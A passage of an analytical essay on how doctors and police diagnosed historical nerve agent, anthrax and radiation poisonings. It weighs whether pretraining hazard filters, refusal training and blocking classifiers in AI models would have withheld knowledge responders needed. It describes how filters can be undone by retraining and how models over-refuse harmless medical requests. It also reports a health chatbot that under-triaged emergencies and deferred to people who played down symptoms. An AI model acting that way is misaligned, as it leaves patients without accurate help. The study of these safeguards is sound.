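| Nothing unusual | 1 to 999,999 | 100 to 999,999 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| A history that suggests an attack (starting chance 1 in 100) | 1 to 99 | 100 to 99 | About one half |

In the first row, a doctor who assumes an ordinary cause will be right roughly 9,999 times in 10,000, so missing the one exception does not in itself show carelessness. In the second row, the doctor sees the same signs but should take the possibility of a nerve agent very seriously.

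In this example, who the patient is matters more than the signs, because the history multiplied the odds by about 10,000 and the signs by only 100. But the history alone cannot identify the poison, because it raises the chance of every poison an attacker might use, including the carfentanil that Stephen Cockroft considered in Salisbury. To tell carfentanil from a nerve agent, a doctor has to know which signs separate them.

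Some signs also deserve a much larger multiplier than 100, such as the single pinpoint pupil of the constable outside Skripal's house.

A patient's history can also mislead responders. If Rowley's drug use made an overdose ten times more likely, it would have cut the odds of a nerve agent to roughly a tenth. The attack in March and the earlier call to the same flat raised those odds again.

A doctor does not need to think a diagnosis is at least 50% likely before ordering a test, but testing everybody would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a cholinesterase test gives a false positive in one patient out of 100. If the chance of poisoning were one in 10,000, a hospital would get about 100 false alarms for every real case, whereas if it were one half, almost every positive result would be real. It makes sense to test when something about the patient does not fit the usual explanation,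 such as an overdose that has not worn off after a day.

The real starting chances are unknown, but they are certainly low. Hughes records no known Novichok poisoning in Britain before Salisbury or since Amesbury. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 1,099 outbreaks that CDC's field investigators worked on between 1988 and 1999. Of these, 44 involved an agent that a terrorist might use, such as plague or anthrax, and none turned out to be an attack. Ten of the 11 plague outbreaks, for example, were in parts of the United States where animals are known to carry the disease.

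These figures help explain why the health secretary at first described Robert Stevens's anthrax as an isolated case. Yet Kaye and Bush argue that even one case of inhaled anthrax should raise suspicion, and Ashford and colleagues argue the same for all such agents. Their advice can be right even if most such suspicions are false, because checking a workplace does far less harm than missing an attack.

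### Are these cases typical?

Responders may usually do worse than they did in these six cases, for two reasons. First, famous attacks attract expert help. The Skripals' doctors had Porton Down nearby, and the police sent Litvinenko's samples to nuclear weapons scientists. Second, a poisoning becomes a known case only if somebody eventually identifies the poison.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because public inquiries tend to follow failures. A doctor who recognises a poisoning at once and treats it may never write about it. Nénot (2009), in *Radiation accidents over the last 60 years*, suspects that doctors have left an unknown number of simple radiation accidents unreported, and that many serious ones have gone unrecognised, with the injuries attributed to ordinary causes.

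Two more incidents provide a rough check. In September 1987 two men in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took part of an abandoned radiotherapy machine to sell as scrap. The part contained caesium-137, which glowed blue, and people gave pieces of the caesium to friends and relatives. The chronology in the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) gives the following intervals.

| Date | Event | Days since first medical visit |
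|---|---|---|
| 15 September | One of the men sees a doctor, who diagnoses an allergic reaction to bad food | 0 |
| 28 September | A doctor at another hospital suspects radiation | 13 |
| 29 September | A physicist measures the radiation | 14 |

Four people died. Officials monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them.

The time to suspicion was slightly longer than in Litvinenko's case, but the delay did much more harm. The four who died were all exposed to the caesium on or after 18 September, at least three days after the first patient saw a doctor. A correct diagnosis on the 15th might therefore have saved all of them. That diagnosis would have been very hard to make, because the patient had vomiting, diarrhoea and a swollen hand and did not know the metal was radioactive. But on 23 September he went into hospital with radiation damage to his skin, which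 doctors mistook for a symptom of a disease. If they had recognised it that day, they might still have saved a six-year-old girl whose father brought fragments home on the 24th.

The radiation was easy to detect once somebody looked. Caesium-137 gives off penetrating gamma rays, and the physicist's meter went to the top of its scale so far from the source that he thought it was broken and fetched another. He was available partly by luck, because he was only visiting the city.

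The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny is closer to the famous cases. He collapsed on a flight on 20 August 2020 and reached a toxicology unit in the Siberian city of Omsk about two hours after his first symptoms. His family had him flown to the Charité hospital in Berlin, arriving about 55 hours after he fell ill. *Novichok nerve agent poisoning* (Steindl, Boehmerle and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors there diagnosed severe cholinesterase inhibition from his signs and blood tests. They gave him atropine and obidoxime, a drug of the same type as pralidoxime, and the signs that atropine treats returned to normal within an hour. A specialist laboratory then found that obidoxime could not free the enzyme, so the doctors stopped it after a day.

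The Berlin doctors had no published clinical details of the five British Novichok patients. They relied largely on existing knowledge of pesticide poisoning, and write that diagnosing organophosphate poisoning "should be straightforward". Diagnosis was probably easier for them than for the doctors in Salisbury, because they knew from the start that their patient was a likely target. Their main test is also widely available, since hospitals use it to check the liver. Scientists identified the poison as a Novichok several days later, but this did not change the treatment. Steindl and colleagues think the decisive step was probably putting Navalny on a ventilator within two to three hours of his first symptoms. As in Salisbury, ventilation did not depend on a diagnosis.

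It is unclear whether the doctors in Omsk recognised that Navalny had been poisoned. Their discharge report listed heavy salivation and sweating, but the diagnoses included a metabolic disturbance of the brain. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the region's chief toxicologist said that Russian medical authorities had found no cholinesterase inhibitors in his blood. But doctors in Berlin found atropine in the samples they took on his arrival, and concluded that he had received it in Omsk. Atropine treats nerve agent poisoning, but doctors also use it for a slow heartbeat, which Navalny had, so its presence does not prove that anyone in Omsk suspected a nerve agent. The doctors there may have missed the cause, or somebody may have known it and deliberately kept quiet, a possibility that none of the four explanations covers.

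Both of these incidents are well known too, so they are an imperfect check. Liu and Liao (2021), in *Long‐term misdiagnosis and neurologic outcomes of thallium poisoning*, describe a 43-year-old man with no public profile. Somebody twice put thallium in his drinks. Over 21 months, doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis, nerve damage from diabetes and Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, before blood and urine tests showed the thallium. He recovered from the other effects but still had nerve damage six years later. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so 21 months is probably not a typical delay, but it is far longer than any patient in the six main cases waited.

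No systematic review seems to have measured how long responders take to diagnose chemical or radiation injuries. The closest is *Reported Radiation Overexposure Accidents Worldwide, 1980-2013* (Coeytaux, Bey and colleagues, 2015), which covers 634 accidents involving 2,390 overexposed people, of whom 190 died. It recorded the dose and the number of days from exposure to death, but not the time to diagnosis, and it excluded criminal acts. It warns that doctors can easily miss or misdiagnose radiation injuries. In one accident, an error in resetting a scanner affected 206 patients and went undetected for 18 months.

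Nénot's list of severe accidents gives a rough idea of how often recognition is delayed. Apart from events that governments kept secret, it contains 37 accidents, of which nine were recognised immediately and 28 after a delay. He meant the list to reflect how often each type occurs among reported accidents, but does not say how long each delay lasted.

Ashford and colleagues describe six infectious disease investigations in which officials considered a deliberate cause. One was a series of anthrax hoaxes in which nobody fell ill. In the other five, health officials recognised a problem between one and 26 days after the first illness, with a median of 14. Investigators established that only two of the five were deliberate. One of these was in Oregon in 1984, when a religious group contaminated salad bars with salmonella and 751 people fell ill. Officials recognised the outbreak within six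 days, but it took several years to establish that it was deliberate.

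## What hazard filters remove from AI models

A language model might have learned much of what the responders in these cases did not know, and a responder could consult it at any hour without knowing which expert to call. The developer's choice of safeguards partly determines whether the answer would be useful. Hazard filtering is one of three safeguards a responder may encounter.

### Filters, refusals and blocked answers

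| Safeguard | What the developer does | What a responder might see |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard filtering | Removes text before pretraining | A vague or wrong answer, because the model never learned the material |
| Refusal training | Trains the model after pretraining to decline certain requests | A refusal, even if the model has learned the answer |
| Blocking classifier | Runs a separate program that checks questions and answers during use | A blocked question or answer |

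Refusal training and blocking classifiers leave the knowledge inside the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) describes training the model to refuse requests that would lower the barriers to developing CBRN weapons. A nurse who asks how to decontaminate a patient is not making such a request, but the model may still refuse. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says it is difficult to make refusals and classifiers robust without making a model worse at harmless requests.

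A company can turn off a blocking classifier without changing the model. Anthropic introduced classifiers in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on its contractors' conversations for the next eleven months. In principle, the company could exempt a poison centre too. A hazard filter cannot be turned off for some users in this way, because the model does not contain the filtered information.

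A filtered model may give a wrong answer instead of refusing. In an emergency, that could be worse than no answer, because a responder who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

### How *Deep Ignorance* chose what to drop

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public account of a hazard filter. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model with little knowledge of biological threats that was otherwise normal. They started from a published collection of 24,453 scientific papers that specialists had identified as related to these threats.

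They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, then check that each was relevant to biological risk. A term qualified only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the threat-related papers, so a qualifying term could still appear more often in ordinary biology. Many of the 6,178 terms on the final list are everyday medical language, such as "immunosuppressive therapies", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly".

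A program then searched every document in the training data for these terms. About 92% of documents passed this screen and got no further check. The researchers could either discard the remaining 8% or send them to a classifier, which they had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier estimated the probability that each document contained the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers discarded any that scored above about 1%.

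They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). The strong filter removed everything the keyword screen flagged. The weak filter did the same in the main stage of training but used the classifier in a shorter final stage, which contained more scientific papers. The filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same amount of text. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

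| Measure | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | None | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final stage | None | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Biological hazard test, multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Biological hazard test, each answer scored separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| General knowledge test | 45% | 43% | 45% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the hazard test, and both filtered models did little or no better when they could not compare the four answers. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come partly from clues in the wording. On the original test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some clues probably remained.

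The filtered models also resisted later training on the missing material for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, point out that somebody with suitable data could still undo the filtering at modest cost. Attackers could exploit this, but a health agency could also use it to restore the removed knowledge, if it had the model's parameters and the right texts.

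### What the tests leave out

*Deep Ignorance* covers only biology, so anthrax is the only agent in the historical cases that falls within its subject. Its hazard test uses harmless proxy questions about topics related to dangerous knowledge, such as virology techniques and the history of biological weapons. A model that fails every question may or may not still know that a painless sore with a black scab may be anthrax.

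The general tests do not settle this either. The main one includes clinical medicine, but the paper averages those scores with scores from dozens of other subjects. To check that the models had kept harmless biology knowledge, the researchers used high school and college biology questions and left out virology because it overlapped too much with the hazard test. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a doctor might notice a loss of virology knowledge.

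Nobody tested whether the models could diagnose a patient, choose a treatment or advise on protective equipment. Even the unfiltered model might have done badly, because the models were not chatbots and the researchers had not built them to compete with the best models of their size. Both the filtered and unfiltered models are public, so a specialist in infectious disease could ask each version the same questions about anthrax and compare their answers.

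### Basketball, oil prices and antibiotics

The filters removed a lot of harmless text. In a set of labelled documents, the keyword screen flagged 98% of its targets, but 56% of the documents it flagged were not targets. Just over a third of the documents in the set were targets. Targets are much rarer in ordinary web text, so the proportion of false alarms there was presumably higher.

Adding the classifier did not prevent obvious mistakes. The paper prints examples of documents that the weak filter removed from the final stage, two chosen at random from each of several sources. One describes a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Others are a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a programmer's question about protecting software and a French translation exercise that mentions drought.

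A few of the printed examples are medical, including an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the scientific papers they removed were often about biomedicine, public health and virology, but they examined only a small sample and did not measure the error rate on the real training data.

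If the filter removes one article on antibiotics, the model can still learn the same material from many others. Knowledge of rare poisonings and infections is probably easier to lose, because fewer texts describe them and those texts are more likely to contain terms on the list. A keyword screen could easily remove a case report on inhaled anthrax along with a paper on the biology of the bacterium.

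Much of this loss came from the researchers' choice to remove too much rather than too little. They expect better classifiers to make fewer mistakes. They also trained a model with a more lenient filter, which discarded a document only if the classifier's score reached 50%. That filter removed less than 1% of the documents in the main stage and about 2% in the final stage.

### Giving a filtered model the missing text

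A filtered model can use hazardous information that somebody includes in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers from the threat-related collection, asking each question once on its own and once with the relevant summary. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when they had the summary.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers considered this a weakness because an attacker could supply the text too, but it could also help responders. A doctor who already suspects anthrax could paste in the official treatment guidance and ask about it, even if the model had learned almost nothing about anthrax in training.

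However, the test was an easy version of that task. The researchers supplied the right passage and designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them after reading it. They did not test whether a filtered model could work out from a patient's signs which passage to look for.

Circuit breaking, another safeguard, can take this option away. It is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Models trained this way struggled to answer even when the summary contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. That makes sense against misuse, but it could leave a responder with a model that cannot properly read the guidance.

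### Anthropic's broader filter

The 2025 experiment at Anthropic covered chemical, radiological and nuclear text as well as biological text, so its scope is closer to the range of agents responders face. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of identifying harmful documents. The most accurate used a large language model and needed too much computation to run on the whole training set, so they chose a much smaller model that scored almost as well.

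At the selected threshold, the model's score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a hazard test where guessing would give 25%. The reported 33% reduction refers to the drop in the model's margin above chance, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, prose, computer code, and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

The evidence that filtering is harmless is weaker than it sounds. The unfiltered model knew little of the hazardous material to begin with, so filtering could remove little, and a small loss in neighbouring subjects would be hard to detect. When Chen and colleagues made the filter more aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. They give one combined hazard score, so it is unclear whether the model lost more knowledge of nerve agents than of anthrax or radioactive poisons.

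Chen and colleagues found fewer mistakes than O'Brien and colleagues did. The samples of flagged text they read matched what they had meant to remove. But one of their results shows how hard it is to predict a filter's effect. When they used the large language model as a second check, which should have made the filter more precise, the model they then trained scored slightly higher on the hazard test than one with no filter at all. They suspect that real documents differed from the artificial ones they had used to test the classifiers.

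Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has a fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wanted one version for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train two models. AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has tried putting each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model. When the model trains on a virology text, only the virology part learns from it. The developer can later delete that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users.

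In experiments on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting part of the model removed the targeted knowledge about as well as filtering would have. A poison centre might one day use a version that keeps the relevant parts. But the researchers tested how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. They also warn that some knowledge may be too closely connected to general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. No Claude model uses the method.

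### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI has described its filtering more briefly. Its documentation for gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025, says the company filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

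That second measure could matter more to a doctor than the filter, because halving a dataset could remove harmless documents as well as the hazardous ones the filter is meant to catch. The paper does not name the datasets, and they may have contained little clinical material.

OpenAI also trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. If one gives no useful answer about a nerve agent, the user may not be able to tell whether it lacks the information or was trained to withhold it.

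OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model stayed below the company's threshold for high biological and chemical capability, even after testers retrained it to be as dangerous as they could. This is reassuring about misuse but provides little evidence about the filter's effect. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, so the model might have stayed below the threshold without the filter.

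### What happens when medicine is the target

The best measurements of lost medical knowledge come from experiments that deliberately removed medicine from training data. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only individual tokens (words or parts of words).

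After either kind of filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions from the public, another AI model graded the token-filtered models as 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered one. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Others were fluent but false, which is more dangerous for a reader who does not know the subject.

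The effect grew with model size. A developer using unfiltered text could have matched the largest filtered model in medicine with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, and matching the resulting model would have taken about one-thirtieth of the computation.

The more useful result of this experiment is the effect on biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep. Removing medicine while trying to keep biology is analogous to removing weapons knowledge while trying to keep clinical toxicology and microbiology. The results do not predict how a hazard filter would affect a clinician, because no developer is likely to remove medicine from a general-purpose model.

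Rathi and Radford found only a slight drop in biology scores and none in more distant subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters and got less reassuring results with a more sensitive measure, the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. The table shows the increase in loss, which rises as that probability falls, for their largest filtered models compared with an unfiltered one.

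| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Filtering documents, plus active suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With either kind of filtering alone, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine, while general knowledge was almost unaffected. Tests of general knowledge would therefore miss most of the unintended damage. A real hazard filter would probably cause less damage overall, because it would remove less than the 20% of text that Glarou and Jaggi removed. But the treatment of nerve agent poisoning may overlap more with text about nerve agents than biology does with medicine, in which case a larger share of the damage would extend to knowledge of treatment.

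In the newer method shown in the last row of the table, Glarou and Jaggi periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering did, but damaged its knowledge of medicine more. It also made medicine about 20 times harder to teach back than filtering alone, so a hospital that wanted to restore the knowledge would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

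Maiwald and colleagues achieved a cleaner separation, but in models that work with protein sequences instead of language. When they removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Biologists have catalogued which proteins come from viruses, but nobody has catalogued which sentences about sarin would help only a doctor.

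Even there, most of the damage was to predictions for human-infecting viruses other than the most dangerous ones, especially the retrovirus family, which the unfiltered models had predicted best.

### Can a filtered model admit that it does not know?

A filtered model would be safer for responders if it declined to answer instead of inventing something. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models that had never seen medical tokens learned this well, refusing medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

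The successful models could identify medical questions, perhaps because the words were unfamiliar, but were worse at distinguishing between branches of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. If a filter had removed both weapons text and clinical toxicology, a developer might therefore find it hard to make the model refuse questions about weapons but still try to answer those about treatment.

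### Which models are filtered?

The public statement about gpt-oss's hazard filter is one of the clearest for any general-purpose model, and it also shows that OpenAI had built such filters for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues list several other developers that have mentioned filtering out harmful content, citing the documentation for Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, among other sources.

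Other descriptions are too general to show that a model lacks knowledge of any particular agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5* mentions filtering to "mitigate potential risks", which could refer to many things besides weapons. For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes "several data cleaning and filtering methods", a phrase that also covers routine work such as removing duplicate text.

Descriptions of the filtering are clearer for two specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and that ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Scientists use these models to study genes and proteins, so a paramedic would have no reason to consult either.

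In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a coauthor of *Deep Ignorance*, called the large AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. A hospital choosing an AI model usually cannot look up what a filter has removed, so it would have to test the model with questions about rare agents before it needed the answers. With a commercial chatbot, a refusal or a blocked answer may be a more likely obstacle than filtered training data, since Anthropic describes refusals and blocking as the way companies limit access to hazardous knowledge today.

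## Whether a filtered AI model would have helped in these cases

The table covers three questions about the most important knowledge that responders lacked in each case, assuming they could have consulted a present-day AI assistant. The entries are judgements, because nobody seems to have tested matched filtered and unfiltered models on any of these cases.

| Missing knowledge | Would a filter probably remove it? | Would anyone have asked an AI model? | Would the answer have come sooner? |
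|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo: patients' clothes give off sarin vapour | In part, but general advice on contaminated clothing would survive | Not in the first hour, when staff expected burns and then had no time | Perhaps by an hour |
| First anthrax patients: a sore like a spider bite can be anthrax | Probably not, because many ordinary medical texts mention it | Perhaps, once the infant got worse | By up to ten days |
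| Postal workers: a taped letter can release enough spores to kill | Nobody had written it down | Probably, since postal managers were already asking CDC | No |
| Litvinenko: a Geiger counter can miss polonium inside the body | Probably not, because it is basic physics | Perhaps, after the negative reading | By up to six days |
| Salisbury: the signs fit a nerve agent as well as an overdose | In part, but texts on pesticide poisoning describe the same signs | Probably, since doctors and police were already searching the internet | By up to a day |
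| Amesbury: drugs alone did not explain Rowley's signs | In part, as in Salisbury | Probably not the police, who thought they knew the cause | No, because the paramedics had already told them |

An assistant could have saved the most time with the infant in New York. If his doctors had asked it at the start of October what else could cause such a sore, it would probably have listed anthrax, and the blood they took on 2 October already contained anthrax DNA. But the doctors had accepted a spider bite as the explanation, so they had no particular reason to ask.

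Litvinenko's doctors could probably have found out from any model trained on school physics what their Geiger counter might miss, but here too, a doctor who trusted the instrument would not have thought to ask.

In Salisbury, Stephen Cockroft could easily have described his patients to an assistant on Sunday evening, since he had already looked up Skripal's name. A filtered model might have suggested pesticide poisoning, which calls for the same cholinesterase test as a nerve agent. But he might well have dismissed the suggestion, because pesticide is an odd explanation for two people collapsing on a city-centre bench. It is more plausible to someone who knows that attackers have used related chemicals as weapons, and a hazard filter may remove some of the texts connecting pesticides to chemical weapons.

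An assistant could have made things worse for the postal workers. If a manager had asked whether sealed mail was safe, a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have given the same wrong answer as CDC, with or without a filter. An assistant that sorted CDC's unread e-mail might have been more useful, because it could have drawn attention to the Canadian study in early October, and a filtered model could do that too.

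In Tokyo, hospitals could not get through to the poison centre, and an AI assistant could have answered them all at once. A filter would probably have done the most harm here, because by late morning the doctors knew the agent was sarin and had questions specific to it.

Today's models have also been trained on news reports and inquiries about these attacks, which no responder had at the time. A filter would probably leave some of that coverage in place. A model that recognises a case like Skripal's might therefore still miss the next unfamiliar agent.

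### Why the loss might be small

Much of what a doctor needs to know about nerve agents is also in texts about farming accidents and suicide attempts. The review *Neurological manifestations of encephalitic alphaviruses, traumatic brain injuries, and organophosphorus nerve agent* puts deaths from organophosphates at about 300,000 a year worldwide, mostly from workplace pesticides and exposures in poorer countries. Doctors have written a great deal about these patients without mentioning weapons. Shinichi Ishimatsu in Tokyo and Navalny's doctors in Berlin both relied largely on experience with pesticides.

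The overlap is better for treatment than for protection. Ishimatsu's experience led him to give atropine, but not to have patients' clothes bagged.

It is also unclear how well models handle pesticide poisoning. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared hospital notes that ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek and physicians wrote about poisoned patients. For pesticides and biological toxins such as wasp venom, ChatGPT's notes scored significantly lower than the physicians', while DeepSeek's were about as good. The paper suggests that DeepSeek may have learned more from Chinese toxicology databases and guidelines, since these poisonings are more common in China. If so, the amount of training text about a class of poison affects how well a model handles the patients, which is what critics of filtering worry about.

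Anthrax is an ordinary disease of livestock, so veterinary books describe it at length. A filter could still remove some of this material by accident. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword screen flagged any document containing two or more terms from its list, and an article about sick cattle could easily contain two. O'Brien and colleagues did not report how much writing on animal anthrax remained after filtering.

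Situational facts are less of a concern, because an assistant connected to the internet could look up a patient's name whatever its training data.

Laboratories would also keep identifying agents as they do now. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes an American network that gives access to public health, military, food, environmental and veterinary laboratories. Their instruments don't depend on what a language model has learned. But somebody has to request the right test first, and for the infant in New York that took ten days.

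### The diagnosis nobody has thought of

Critics of filtering can argue that an assistant would be most useful during those ten days. A doctor who suspects sarin can call a poison centre, but one who suspects heroin has no reason to. That doctor might still paste the patient's notes into an assistant for a summary, and the assistant could then point out that heavy salivation does not fit an overdose and suggest what would. It could not do so if it had never learned the rarer explanation.

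Giving a filtered model a database of the missing texts, as EleutherAI proposed, solves only part of this problem. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for LiverTox, a medical reference that doctors find hard to use at the bedside because it is laid out like an encyclopedia. They split its 1,343 drug entries into 8,759 passages and built a search that gives priority to the drug in question. This suits liver injury because the notes usually list what the patient has been taking, whereas a nerve agent victim's notes will not list sarin.

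Software could instead search automatically using the patient's signs, so nobody would have to suspect anything first. This should help, but the evidence so far is limited. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models the relevant summary, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that a model may do best when it has both learned the subject and been given the text. A real search would also be less reliable than supplying the right summary, because searching for "unconscious, small pupils, vomiting" would return mostly pages about opioids.

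Supporters of filtering can also reply that doctors don't need a model to open a reference site. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about attackers, who gain little from a model if they can search for hazardous text and read it directly. The reply works for doctors who already know what they are looking for.

The two sides also interpret the same test results differently. Filtering hardly changed general scores, so O'Brien and colleagues think filters that remove too little are a more common concern than filters that remove too much. But none of their tests involved diagnosis, and they warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests do not show.

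### Written cases and real patients

A filter can only remove help that the unfiltered model would have given, so it matters how well models diagnose poisonings. Brown, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*, gave seven models short written cases of 25 rare or complicated poisonings, chosen by a panel of teaching staff. The models diagnosed between 88% and 96% of the cases correctly and usually recommended suitable tests. One model, which the abstract calls GPT 4.0, sometimes gave specific doses or antidote details that needed careful checking.

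*Performance of GPT-4o in the management of toxicological exposures* (Özer, Bulbul and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 30 trainee emergency doctors on 30 scenarios based on real poisonings. A medical toxicologist supplied the correct answers. The table shows agreement with the toxicologist on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Group | Choice of antidote | Treatment to speed removal of the poison |
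|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Senior trainees | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Junior trainees | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The most relevant test for anthrax is by Armitage, who gave four leading models 18 written cases on 10 December 2025. Five cases described diseases an attacker might spread (anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and viral haemorrhagic fever), and 13 described illnesses that resemble them. Each model ranked five possible diagnoses for each case. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked the correct diagnosis first in all 18 cases. ChatGPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 each failed to do so in two cases, although ChatGPT still had the correct diagnosis lower in its list. At least one model got only three of the five diseases an attacker might spread right.

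Those are good results, but 13 lookalikes are too few to measure the false alarm rate. A model that wrongly suspected an attack disease in one lookalike out of five would have about a 5% chance of judging all 13 correctly. A hospital could not work with that many false alarms. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* reports that hoaxes after the 2001 letters overwhelmed testing laboratories.

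A test can also reward the mistake that responders made in Salisbury. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on five emergencies, including an opioid overdose, and both scored full marks for diagnosis. None of the five was a nerve agent poisoning that looked like an overdose, so a model that always blamed opioids for small pupils and weak breathing would have passed.

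Models have done much worse with the records of real patients. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (Oberländer, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026) used 870 cases from a Munich hospital in which patients had taken an average of 2.7 drugs. Each model used the notes and vital signs to predict which of 14 drug classes were present, and laboratory results provided the correct answers. The F1 score combines the share of the classes present that the model found with the share of its guesses that were right. Repeating the drugs in the patient's history scored 49%. Six models without special training did little or no better, scoring between 48% and 53%.

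Training a small model on cases from the same hospital raised its score to 64%. On 25 test cases, the model found 19 drugs that a toxicologist missed, and the toxicologist found three that the model missed. But the model also wrongly named 15 drugs that the toxicologist left out, while the toxicologist wrongly named six that the model left out. A comparison with one toxicologist on 25 cases is too small to show that the model is better than specialists.

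Nerve agents were not among the 14 classes. In one printed example, the trained model inferred opiates from small pupils, slow breathing and known heroin use. This reasoning works for most patients, but it misled police officers and a hospital specialist about Rowley. More training of this kind could make a model better at recognizing common poisonings but less likely to suggest a rare one.

The results from Nigeria were even worse. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify viral infections from records of first visits to four hospitals. It used records from 481 patients with a confirmed virus and 1,348 without one. Four open-weight models did no better than guessing when given only the patient's record. A simple statistical model trained on earlier patients was right 79% of the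 time. The clinicians' first suspicions were right 54.8% of the time, but this probably understates their ability because the figure comes from an optional box on a form.

Luebbert and colleagues also tried automatic search. For each patient, software found the 20 most similar earlier patients and told the language models which of them had a virus. The models improved but still did worse than the statistical model. This method would be even weaker for a nerve agent, because a hospital would have no similar earlier patients. The researchers also told the models to answer "unknown" when they lacked information, but the models rarely did.

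Both studies included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family with a hazard filter. In Munich, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 49%, about the same as the other untrained models, and in Nigeria both sizes did as badly as models from Meta and DeepSeek. These results give no sign that the filter was the main problem. The evidence is weak, though, because the models differ in many other ways and the Munich study involved only recreational and prescription drugs.

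The written cases went much better partly because the models were different, and the strongest ones took only the written tests. But whoever writes a case also knows the answer, and so includes the details that matter and leaves out most of those that don't. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, a 2025 review, warns that real records are often incomplete and may not give the timing, the dose or even the substance. Real records can also include irrelevant details, as the notes on Rowley would have done with several true statements about drugs.

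Misleading information can affect a model as it affects a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's health service for the public with 60 cases in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the service directed the patient to less urgent care than doctors thought necessary, including some patients who were close to respiratory failure. When a relative or friend played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases changed significantly, usually towards less urgent care. If the police had told an assistant in Amesbury that the patients were drug users, it might have repeated their view, much as the hospital did.

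### Do clinicians use these models, and do the models answer?

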